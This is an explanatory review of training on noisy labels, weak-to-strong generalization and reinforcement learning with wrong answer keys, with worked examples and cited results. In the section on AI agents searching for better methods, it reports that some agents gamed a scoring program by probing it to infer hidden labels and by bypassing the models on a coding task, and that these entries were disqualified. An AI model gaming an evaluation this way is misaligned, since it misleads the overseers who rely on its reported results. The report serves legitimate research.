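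Baygorrea and Gomes report that a network trained on MNIST with 40% of the labels wrong gave the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled images after five passes through the data. It had memorized half of the wrong labels by about the 20th pass and 98% by the 200th.

A model can become more accurate than its labels because the correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones during training. With cross-entropy loss, each example pushes up the score of its labelled class by 1 minus the probability that the model gives that class, and pushes down the score of every other class by that class's probability. For example, an untrained network might give each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. If it trains on 100 similar pictures of cats, 60 of them labelled correctly, the correct labels push the "cat" score up by 60 × 0.9 = 54 and the wrong ones push it down by 40 × 0.1 = 4, so the network starts to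 recognize cats.

If the pictures were identical, the pushes would balance once "cat" reached a probability of 0.6. But real pictures differ in small details. Once the network gives the labels of the correctly labelled pictures a probability close to 1, those pictures hardly push at all, while each mislabelled picture still pushes hard towards its wrong label. The network gradually fits the wrong labels using details specific to each picture.

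Liu and colleagues prove that early learning and later memorization occur even in a simple linear classifier, under certain conditions on the data. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) prove a related result for large neural networks. The first training steps fit essentially only the correct labels, and the weights must move far from their starting values to fit the wrong ones.

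Networks don't always fit the right labels before they memorize the wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that learned arithmetic from data in which some answers were wrong, using the whole training set at every step. They memorized the wrong answers faster than they fitted the right ones. The suggested explanation is that each wrong answer can have a larger effect on training than each right one.

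### Stopping early

The simplest way to use early learning is to stop training a network when its accuracy is near its peak. Checking accuracy on separate examples can locate that point, even if their labels are as faulty as the training labels. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments with 40% wrong labels, checking on 1,000 such examples gave a network within 0.3 points of the best one's accuracy. Toner and Storkey likewise found that faulty validation labels often suffice. Waiting until the training loss leveled off gave Baygorrea and Gomes a network 28.9 points less accurate than the best, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorizes mistakes.

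*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) presents Label Wave, a method for deciding when to stop training without using separate examples. It tracks how many training predictions change from one pass to the next and stops when this number first reaches a low point, before memorization makes the predictions unstable again. In Baygorrea and Gomes's tests, its best version came within about 1 point of the peak even with 80% wrong labels, although they used correct labels to choose that version. Label Wave is unsuitable when there are few or no label errors, because the predictions may then never become unstable.

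Liu and colleagues' early-learning regularization lets training continue. It keeps a running average t of the probabilities that the network has given for each example, and adds a term to the loss:

λ × ln(1 − p·t)

Here p holds the network's current probabilities, p·t is the sum over classes of p times t, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term becomes more negative as p and t agree on one class, so it rewards the network for keeping its earlier answer. This counteracts the push towards the wrong label on mislabelled examples and keeps the push towards the right label from fading on correctly labelled ones. Adding the term raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% of CIFAR-10's labels randomized, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80% randomized.

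These defences preserve whatever the network learned first, which may include a systematic error. Baygorrea and Gomes also changed 40% of MNIST labels to the next digit, so that some 3s became 4s. After one pass, the network reproduced the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images, compared with 0.8% when the same number of errors were scattered. It made the same substitution on about 19% of all the images, so it was not memorizing individual labels. The true digit was still the most common label here. If it were not, a network stopped early would still learn the wrong answer.

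Real label errors fall between the two extremes. Wei and colleagues trained networks on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, which keeps a wrong label whenever any of the three annotators gave one. Ordinary training reached 77.7% accuracy, 9 points lower than with artificial errors that confused the same classes equally often. The networks memorized the human errors more easily, probably because people make mistakes on ambiguous or misleading pictures. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) identifies some wrong human labels that networks predict even when the picture is left out of training, which means the networks have learned the error as a pattern.

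Even so, an extended version of early-learning regularization reached 91.1% accuracy when trained on those labels. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' estimate that the most common label is wrong for at most 4% of CIFAR-10N pictures.

Label errors from the web may behave differently from random ones. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) replaced correctly labelled training pictures with wrongly labelled ones from image searches. After its peak, accuracy fell much less than with random errors, and hardly at all when the task was to tell car models apart. They concluded that networks may not learn the correct pattern first when the errors come from the web, and that early stopping may therefore help less. But the fall may have been smaller partly because web errors did less harm overall. For networks trained from scratch on cars, peak accuracy averaged 77.7%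 with web errors and 53.8% with random ones.

### Knowledge from earlier training

A pretrained model may need labels mainly to show it which task to perform. Jiang and colleagues found that networks that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better after fine-tuning on faulty web labels. The correlation was 0.91 on everyday objects and 0.88 on cars, and it disappeared when they trained the same architectures from scratch. The result for cars is better evidence because the everyday objects came from ImageNet, so the networks had already seen correct labels for them.

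Pretraining can help even without labels. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) describes networks that first learned to recognize altered versions of the same picture. Training them on faulty labels afterward gave higher accuracy than skipping the pretraining, and made it easier to tell right labels from wrong ones.

Language models provide stronger evidence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method in which a pretrained model generates its own labels, favouring labels that are coherent with each other, and then trains on them. On three tasks, including checking solutions to school mathematics problems, this matched training on the benchmarks' reference labels and beat training on labels from crowd workers. But the method can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. An assistant trained this way did better on chat and safety than one trained on high-quality human labels,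 but worse on mathematics and coding.

Pretraining brings in information from outside the labels, so it can correct a mistake that every labeller makes. Training strong models on weaker models' labels relies on this. The correction fails if the pretraining data contain the same mistake, or if the new labels outweigh what the model learned in pretraining.

A simplified calculation shows how few labels it might take for a model to learn the labellers' mistaken rule. Suppose the model initially favours the correct rule over the mistaken one by 1,000 to 1, and the two rules disagree on 5% of yes-or-no questions. If labellers follow their own rule 90% of the time, each label that follows it on a disputed question favours the mistaken rule by 9 to 1. Twenty labels will include about one disputed question, so the model will still strongly favour the correct rule. A hundred will include about five.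 If the labels on all five follow the mistaken rule, they favour it by 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1, which outweighs the model's initial preference. Actual training doesn't weigh evidence this neatly, but the example suggests why a small fine-tuning set can be safer than a large one with the same systematic error.

### What further training does to the surplus

If training continues on the same labels, much of the model's advantage over them can disappear. Baygorrea and Gomes's results for scattered errors on MNIST show how much:

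| Accuracy of the training labels | Best accuracy on new digits | Accuracy after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 60% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 40% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 20% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

With labels that were 60% accurate, the network was at one point 36.5 percentage points more accurate than they were, but it ended only 5.9 points ahead. With labels that were 20% accurate, it lost its entire lead over them.

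On harder tasks, ordinary training may not produce a model more accurate than its labels. The labels in CIFAR-100N are 59.8% accurate, and the network that Wei and colleagues trained on them in the ordinary way reached 55.5% on new pictures. The best of the specialized methods they compared reached 71.1%, not far below the 76.7% that ordinary training achieved with correct labels. Some of the labels counted as wrong name another object in the picture, such as a man holding a flatfish, so the labels as a whole are somewhat better than their score.

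Memorizing wrong labels does not always damage a model's answers to new questions. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines language models trained on problems such as four-digit addition, with some wrong answers in the training set. The models learned the general method first and the wrong answers later. They ended with near-perfect accuracy on new problems, better than that of their labels, but still repeated the wrong answers they had memorized for the mislabelled problems.

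A developer who tracks only how often the model agrees with its training labels will not notice that its accuracy is falling. In the MNIST experiment with 40% wrong labels, agreement rose from 59.1% after five passes through the training set to 98.7% at the end, while true accuracy on new digits fell by 30 points.

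## Weak-to-strong generalization

Labels from a weaker model are easy to obtain, but their errors are mostly systematic, so a stronger model can learn to repeat them. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the stronger model trains on such labels and still becomes more accurate than the weaker one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the term and the standard experiment. The experiment used a weak model in place of human labellers to study how people might one day train AI systems that are better than people at the task.

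### The three models in the experiment

The experiment needs a task for which good reference labels already exist. Burns and colleagues then trained three models:

1. **The weak supervisor.** They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on half of the reference labels, then used it to label the other half of the examples.
2. **The strong student.** They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels, without showing it any reference labels.
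3. **The strong ceiling.** They fine-tuned the same large model on reference labels, to find out how well it could do with good supervision.

The student's task is to exceed the weak labels, and the benchmark's reference labels stand in for the true answers. The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on reference labels.

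In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that classified 56.6% of ImageNet images correctly. The student was a simple classifier that used the internal features of DINO ViT-B/8, a network pretrained on unlabeled images. It reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with the reference labels, so the PGR was (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or 0.42. A higher PGR doesn't imply a more accurate student. A student that used a smaller DINO network reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was 0.58 because it reached only 63.7% with the reference labels.

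The ceiling is also imperfect, because the reference labels contain errors of their own.

### Results on language, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. These models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the experiment and compare their own methods with the original ones.

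The first group of tasks was 22 language datasets converted into yes-or-no questions. The students almost always did better than their supervisors. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%.

On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best next move, the PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only somewhat smaller than the student, but it was close to zero for the smallest supervisors. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

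Bootstrapping through intermediate models helped in chess. The weak supervisor labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. The method brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

A reward model predicts which of two responses people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Students trained as reward models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. The PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first learned to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without seeing which responses people preferred. Burns and colleagues did not establish why ordinary fine-tuning worked much better on the language tasks.

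Part of the reason may be that the ability to do the language tasks was easy to elicit from a large model. On many of these tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on reference labels.

### Students that copy their supervisor

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. The student was learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes. It could not have been memorizing individual labels through repetition, because its accuracy began to fall before it had seen every example once.

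Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required reference labels. Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest gave only about 5 of those points. A student that copies its supervisor's systematic errors also agrees more with the held-out weak labels, because they contain the same errors.

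Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor on test questions, and the rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, this happens only if more than half of the student's mistakes are on questions that the supervisor also got wrong. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and a student is right on 75. If they share 20 mistakes, both are right on 65 questions and both are wrong on 20, so they agree on 85. If they share only 5 mistakes, they agree on 50 + 5 = 55.

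Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data are limited.

They then varied how easily the student could copy the supervisor's errors. In one test, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of a language model's internal features. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it ended up only slightly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with labels that had the same number of random errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

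This may explain why several standard remedies for label noise failed. Low-rank fine-tuning, stronger weight decay and a loss function designed for noisy labels brought no clear improvement. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues obtained their best language results by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for keeping its own answer:

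loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

Here f and w are the student's and the supervisor's probabilities for "yes", and h is the student's own answer rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". CE is the cross-entropy loss between the student's probability and the target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students, or 0.5 for the others.

Training with this formula is equivalent to training on a single blended target, (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor gives it 0.3. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training moves the student slightly further towards "yes".

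The same calculation applies if the supervisor is right and the student is wrong. The added term contains no evidence about which of them is right, so it helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when the student confidently disagrees. That is plausible for a large pretrained student with a very weak supervisor, but less likely when the two are close in ability.

A student could also satisfy the added term by answering "yes" to everything. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold separately for each batch so that half of the student's answers counted as "yes". This suited their datasets, in which the two answers were about equally common, but it is impractical when there are many possible answers.

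With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the new loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced copying, mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student agreed with the reference labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

The loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students. It also helped little, or did some harm, when student and supervisor were close in strength and on datasets where larger models did worse even with reference labels. Bootstrapping gave the best results for chess, and the extra training on conversations gave the best results for reward modelling.

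### Why a poor fit to the labels can be a good sign

A model can learn from a supervisor and end up more accurate than the supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines complementary knowledge as an explanation for how a student with 60% accuracy can train on labels from a 70% accurate supervisor and reach 75%. If their mistakes are independent, then out of 100 questions, both are right on 42, only the supervisor on 28, and only the student on 18. Together they have 88 right answers, which leaves room for the student to reach 75. If the student's 60 right answers were all among the supervisor's 70, they would have only 70 between them.

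Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a more precise result for tasks where the answer is a number. They measure error as the average squared difference from the true answer. The student's misfit is the average squared difference between its predictions and the weak labels after training. Under their assumptions:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

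The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least the amount of its misfit. For example, let each input consist of two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The true answer is 2x₁, and the supervisor predicts 2.5x₁ + x₂. The supervisor's error is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. A student that can use only x₁ will fit the labels best by predicting 2.5x₁. Its misfit is 1 and its error is 0.25, because it cannot reproduce the supervisor's x₂ term but still inherits the error in the x₁ coefficient.

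A student that could use both numbers would copy the labels perfectly, so its misfit and its improvement would both be 0. In this theory, a strong student is one whose features make the true answer easy to express and the supervisor's mistakes hard to express.

The proof is geometric. Training finds the point closest to the weak labels among all the predictions the student can make. The true answers are also among those predictions. If the set of possible predictions is convex, meaning that any average of two members is also a member, then the lines from the closest point to the weak labels and to the true answers meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between the weak labels and the true answers is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the closest point to each of them.

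Misfit is useful because developers can measure it without true answers. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on artificial and real data, the improvement was almost equal to the misfit. The theorem applies only to the misfit that remains after the student has fitted the labels as closely as it can, and only if the student can express the true answer, at least approximately. A student that disagrees because it lacks the right features may gain nothing. The theorem also makes the strong assumption of convexity, which holds when developers train only the last linear layer of a network, but generally not when they train the whole network.

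*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy loss. It also relaxes the convexity condition by letting the student be a weighted average of several models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers a different theory, which explains how a student can correct wrong labels and also handle examples that have no label. In the paper's example, a simple rule labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabelled. A student that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by looking for the same two words, but it then has no basis for classifying the other reviews. A simple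 classifier that uses features from a pretrained language model does better than the rule on the labelled reviews and reasonably well on the unlabelled ones.

The theory depends on which examples the student treats as similar. The rule would wrongly label "It's incredible that anyone paid for this" as positive, but would correctly label the similar sentence "It's horrible that anyone paid for this" as negative. A student that usually gives similar sentences the same answer cannot reproduce the first label without getting the second wrong, which raises its training loss. Lang and colleagues prove that the student corrects the supervisor's errors if the wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours and the student gives most neighbours the same answer. A similar condition covers the unlabelled examples.

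The condition fails if the errors are clustered. If a supervisor labels every wolf in snow as a dog, most of the neighbours of a mislabelled wolf are also mislabelled, so the student can easily learn the error. The student might still get these pictures right if its pretrained features place wolves in snow close to other wolves. The result therefore depends on the student's representation as well as the supervisor's error rate.

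### When more weak labels help and when they harm

With unlimited weak labels and enough capacity, a student that minimizes the ordinary loss will reproduce its supervisor exactly. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculate how many labels are too many in a simple case. Their supervisor and student are linear models with the same features and training method, and neither uses early stopping or regularization. The student can still become more accurate than the supervisor, because a limited number of weak labels does not fully determine the supervisor's formula. The student misses much of what the supervisor has learned if it has too few labels, and also picks up the supervisor's errors if it has too many. With a number in between, it can retain more of the useful signal than of the errors.

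The best number depends on the noise in the supervisor's own training data and on how unevenly the useful information is spread over the features. In some cases, the student improves in two separate ranges but not in the gap between them. Zeinalpour and Najafi also study students with more features than their supervisor. Adding labels helps such a student if its number of features is the limit, but eventually removes its advantage if the number of labels is the limit.

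There is evidence from language models as well as linear models. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more labels from the weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that a student's error can fall faster than its supervisor's as the amount of data grows, but not if the supervisor has the best possible settings, such as model size and regularization strength. If the supervisor's error comes mainly from noise in its training data, a student with well-chosen settings can always improve faster. The student may even approach the right answer when the supervisor's error does not shrink at all. Some weak-to-strong gains may therefore come from compensating for a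 poorly tuned supervisor, and a developer could get part of the same benefit by tuning the supervisor.

### Choosing which weak labels to trust

A developer can also try to discard wrong labels before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict whether each weak label is correct. Its input is the weak model's internal state at the end of its answer, which may contain signs of an error that do not appear in the answer. The researchers train the trust function on a dataset with reference labels, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU. They then apply it to weak labels on other datasets of the same format and train the student on the labels with the highest scores.

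The results below are average accuracies on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The weak model was OLMo2-1B (43.1% accurate) for the first student and Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) for the second.

| Labels used to train the student | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Reference labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

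Filtering greatly improved OLMo2's results, but Qwen3 did nearly as well with unfiltered labels. Across the eight model combinations, filtered labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from reference labels in five, better in one and worse in two.

The table also shows a weakness of PGR. The Qwen3 student was far more accurate than its supervisor before any fine-tuning, so by the usual formula it had already recovered (79.4 − 52.6)/(87.0 − 52.6), or 78%, of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the student's accuracy before fine-tuning. On their measure, training on random weak labels achieved 87% of the possible improvement for Qwen3-14B but only 12% for OLMo2-13B.

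The method also worked on mathematics, with less room for improvement. Training on the filtered output of Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 4.3% of the test problems, raised Qwen3-8B from 18.9% to 26.6%. Unfiltered output gave 26.0% and reference answers 27.4%.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that the selected weak label was often the best answer when the reference label was not. However, the trust function learns from reference labels, so if these contain a systematic error, it may learn to trust weak labels with the same error. It also becomes less reliable when the task format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

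Other filters use agreement between judges. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali et al., 2026) trains a model to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. It sorts the weak labels by whether several automatic judges agree on a step and whether they agree on similar steps. Balancing the types of labels and leaving out unhelpful ones gave competitive results with fewer labels. Like majority voting, this method cannot catch mistakes that the judges share.

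Developers who have several weak models must also decide which ones to use. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves, for linear students, that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best choice. In the earlier example with x₁ and x₂, suppose the true answer is again 2x₁ and the student can use only x₁. Supervisor A predicts 3x₁ and has an error of 1, while supervisor B predicts 2x₁ + 2x₂ and has an error of 4. A student trained on A's labels learns 3x₁ and inherits all of A's error, while one trained on B's labels learns the correct answer, 2x₁.

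Nobody can discover this from the predictions alone. If the true answer were 3x₁, the two supervisors would make identical predictions, but A would be the better choice. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can settle such cases in general, but that a few correct labels often can. The number of labels needed depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, which is always less than the number of supervisors, and not on how many features the student has. These results do not cover fine-tuning a whole network, but they suggest that a small set of carefully checked labels is most useful for deciding between supervisors whose students disagree.

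### Using the student's own labels

If the student already knows more than its supervisor, a developer might do without the supervisor. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* starts by having a pretrained model label every example, then resolves contradictions. For instance, if the model prefers response A to B in one comparison and B to A in another, at least one label must change. The scalable version of the method then repeats the following steps:

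1. Divide the examples into several groups, keeping examples that could contradict each other together.
2. For each group, train the model on the labels of all the other groups and use it to relabel the group.
3. Resolve any new contradictions in favour of the more probable labels.
4. Combine the groups and train the model on the new labels.

Relabelling in this way favours labels that the model can predict from the others, so it tends to remove stray mistakes, which are hard to predict. Reinforcement learning can use a model's majority answer for a similar purpose.

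*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation based on coherence, which it defines as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to a set of answers. Choosing a coherent set acts as regularization, because it favours rules that are simple under the pretrained model. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide to which rules are simple, since it was trained on the largest available sample of data. But a misconception applied consistently across the answers is also coherent, so this method would reinforce it.

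Unsupervised elicitation has been less successful outside the three tasks described earlier. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested a version of it and other established methods on new datasets for judging chat responses, mathematics and code. Most of the methods had a PGR of only about 0.2.

### AI agents that searched for better methods

These tests were part of a project at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong training on their own. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments, and sharing their code and findings. Their best method reached 0.97, and the whole search cost about $18,000.

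One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong. It asks the strong model for its preference in several different wordings and learns how the weak model's reliability varies with signs such as its confidence. It then combines the two sources by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model considers response A better with a probability of 0.9, but the weak label says B. If the weak model is right 70% of the time on such examples, the probability that A is better is:

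(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

If the weak model is right 95% of the time, the student's answer gets a probability of 0.32, so the weak label is favored. The method trains the student on these probabilities, then uses the student's predictions to update the estimates. The auxiliary confidence loss, by contrast, gives the student's answer the same weight however reliable the weak label is.

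The figure of 0.97 may be inflated, because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked and so adapt their methods to the test set. Some also cheated, for example by changing a single prediction and working out the correct label from whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked, bypassing both models. The researchers say they detected and disqualified such entries.

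Tests on other data are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial answers, which were much less accurate on code.

The gains did not carry over when Wen and colleagues applied the method based on Bayes' rule to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. The model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B, and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. They tried only one method on one task,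 so the result does not show that weak-to-strong training fails for large models in general.

### Human errors and human answers in the pretraining data

Burns and colleagues point out two features of their experiments that may make weak-to-strong training look more effective than it would be with human labellers. The first is that large language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing and can predict human mistakes well, whereas nobody has trained them to predict the mistakes of small models. A student might therefore copy a human supervisor's mistakes more readily than a small model's.

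Burns and colleagues made the supervisor trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that said whether the weak model thought the proposed answer was correct. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the auxiliary confidence loss. This is a worst case, because predicting a human labeller is harder than reading the label in the prompt. Still, it suggests that much of the students' success came from the difficulty of copying their supervisors. It also lends some support to Christiano and colleagues' concern that training could produce a model that simulates its labellers.

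The form of the errors also matters. In another test, the researchers gave every set of labels the same accuracy but put the errors in different places. When they put all the errors on the longest questions, students learned to copy them much faster than they copied a weak model's errors. A person who tires of reading long questions might make similar mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggested a more direct test of this concern, using labels from schoolchildren to check whether the results hold for human supervisors.

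The second problem is that the pretraining data may already contain good human answers. The language benchmarks include simple science questions much like those people discuss online, and the chess games in the pretraining data came only from players rated at least 1800. Weak labels may then be enough to bring out an ability the model learned by imitating competent people. The model would have no such examples for abilities beyond those of any person.

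The experiment with AlexNet and DINO partly answers this objection. DINO had learned from pictures without labels, and the students still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap, so pretraining doesn't have to include the answers. But DINO's pretraining did include many pictures of ordinary objects, and features that distinguish such objects may be easier to bring out than a skill developed through reinforcement learning.

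This second problem matters if the aim is to supervise models that know things no person does, because human answers in the pretraining data then make the experimental results too optimistic. For a developer with a badly labelled dataset of ordinary questions, those answers are an advantage.

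## Reinforcement learning against a wrong answer key

A student in the weak-to-strong experiments trains directly on each label. In reinforcement learning, the model trains only on the rewards for its own rollouts, not on the stored answer. A wrong key can therefore reinforce only mistakes that the model already sometimes makes.

### How a wrong key reverses the update

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm for this training, judges each rollout against the others for the same question. The advantage of rollout i, which earned reward rᵢ, is:

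Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Many versions also limit how much one step can change a rollout's probability (clipping) or penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times. Six rollouts reach the true answer, two make the same mistake, and the key contains that mistake. The rewards are six 0s and two 1s, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58, and each wrong one has (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73. With a correct key, each advantage would have the same size but the opposite sign.

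The table compares this case with three others. In all of them, six of the eight rollouts are correct.

| Answer key | Each correct rollout | Wrong rollout that matches the key | Wrong rollout that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.58 | – | −1.73 |
| Wrong, and both wrong rollouts match it | −0.58 | +1.73 | – |
| Wrong, and one of the wrong rollouts matches it | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, and no rollout matches it | 0 | – | 0 |

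The same advantage applies to every word of a rollout, so training makes a correct rollout's sound reasoning less likely, along with its final answer. A mistake that matches the key gets a larger boost when it is rare. If six of the eight rollouts make that mistake, the two correct ones each have an advantage of −1.73. Once the model always gives the key's wrong answer, all eight rollouts earn full reward, every advantage is zero, and the question has no further effect.

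### Active and inactive labels

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model has some chance of producing it and inactive if it has none. An inactive label wastes the computing time spent on its rollouts but does not push the model towards a mistake. In supervised learning, by contrast, cross-entropy loss pushes the model towards every wrong label, however low the probability the model assigns it.

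Whether a wrong label has any effect depends on the sampled answers. If the model makes the label's mistake 5% of the time, the mistake appears in about a third of groups of eight rollouts, and the label has no effect in the rest. A label copied from another question will usually have no effect. A label that contains a common arithmetic slip, or that was written by a similar model, is more likely to have one.

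Yang and colleagues measured the difference by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive errors, they replaced correct answers with strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they used wrong answers that the model had just produced, drawing new ones as training went on. Renewing the wrong answers makes the test harsh, because a fixed wrong answer can become inactive if the model stops making that mistake.

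The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 24.8% before training. The columns marked "refined" show results with a label-correction method that Yang and colleagues propose.

| Share of labels wrong | Inactive errors | Inactive, refined | Active errors | Active, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
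| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

With ordinary training, 10% active errors did about as much damage as 30% inactive ones. At 90%, active errors left the model worse than before training, while it still gained 11 points with inactive errors. With half the labels wrong, the model's average score on three benchmarks outside mathematics was 57.2% for inactive errors and 49.1% for active ones.

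### Early correctness on mislabelled questions

A model can get better at answering a question even when the answer key for that question is wrong. Yang and colleagues took the most common answer among a question's rollouts as the model's prediction and compared it with the true answer during training. With half the labels wrong, accuracy at first rose about equally on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions. Later, it kept rising on the correctly labelled questions but lagged on the mislabelled ones. They call the early pattern "Early Correctness Coherence".

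Their explanation is that all questions share the same model weights. Learning to solve one equation correctly tends to help with similar equations, including any with a wrong key. This benefit competes with the direct push towards the wrong answer. In their simplified theory, the correct answer gains ground on mislabelled questions if the share of wrong labels is below:

critical share = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

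γ measures how much an update on a correctly labelled question helps on a mislabelled one, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on the two kinds of question. If the advantages are equally large, the critical share is 50% when γ is 1 and 33% when γ is 0.5. Above the critical share, the theory predicts that the model will come to favour the wrong answers.

The theory requires the correct answer to be more probable than the wrong label at the start of training. It therefore applies best to questions on which the model is already better than its key, and offers no guarantee where the key contains the mistake the model is most likely to make.

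### Replacing the key with the majority answer

Online label refinement, the method in the "refined" columns, uses this early improvement to correct labels during training. It records the majority answer for each question at every pass through the data, along with the share of rollouts that gave it. After a few passes, it replaces the stored label with the current majority answer if that answer meets two conditions:

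- **Rising agreement.** A straight line fitted to the majority answer's share over the passes must slope upwards by more than a set threshold. A threshold of 0.05 per pass gave the best results in most settings.
- **A consistent answer.** The current majority answer must also be the one that has been in the majority most often so far.

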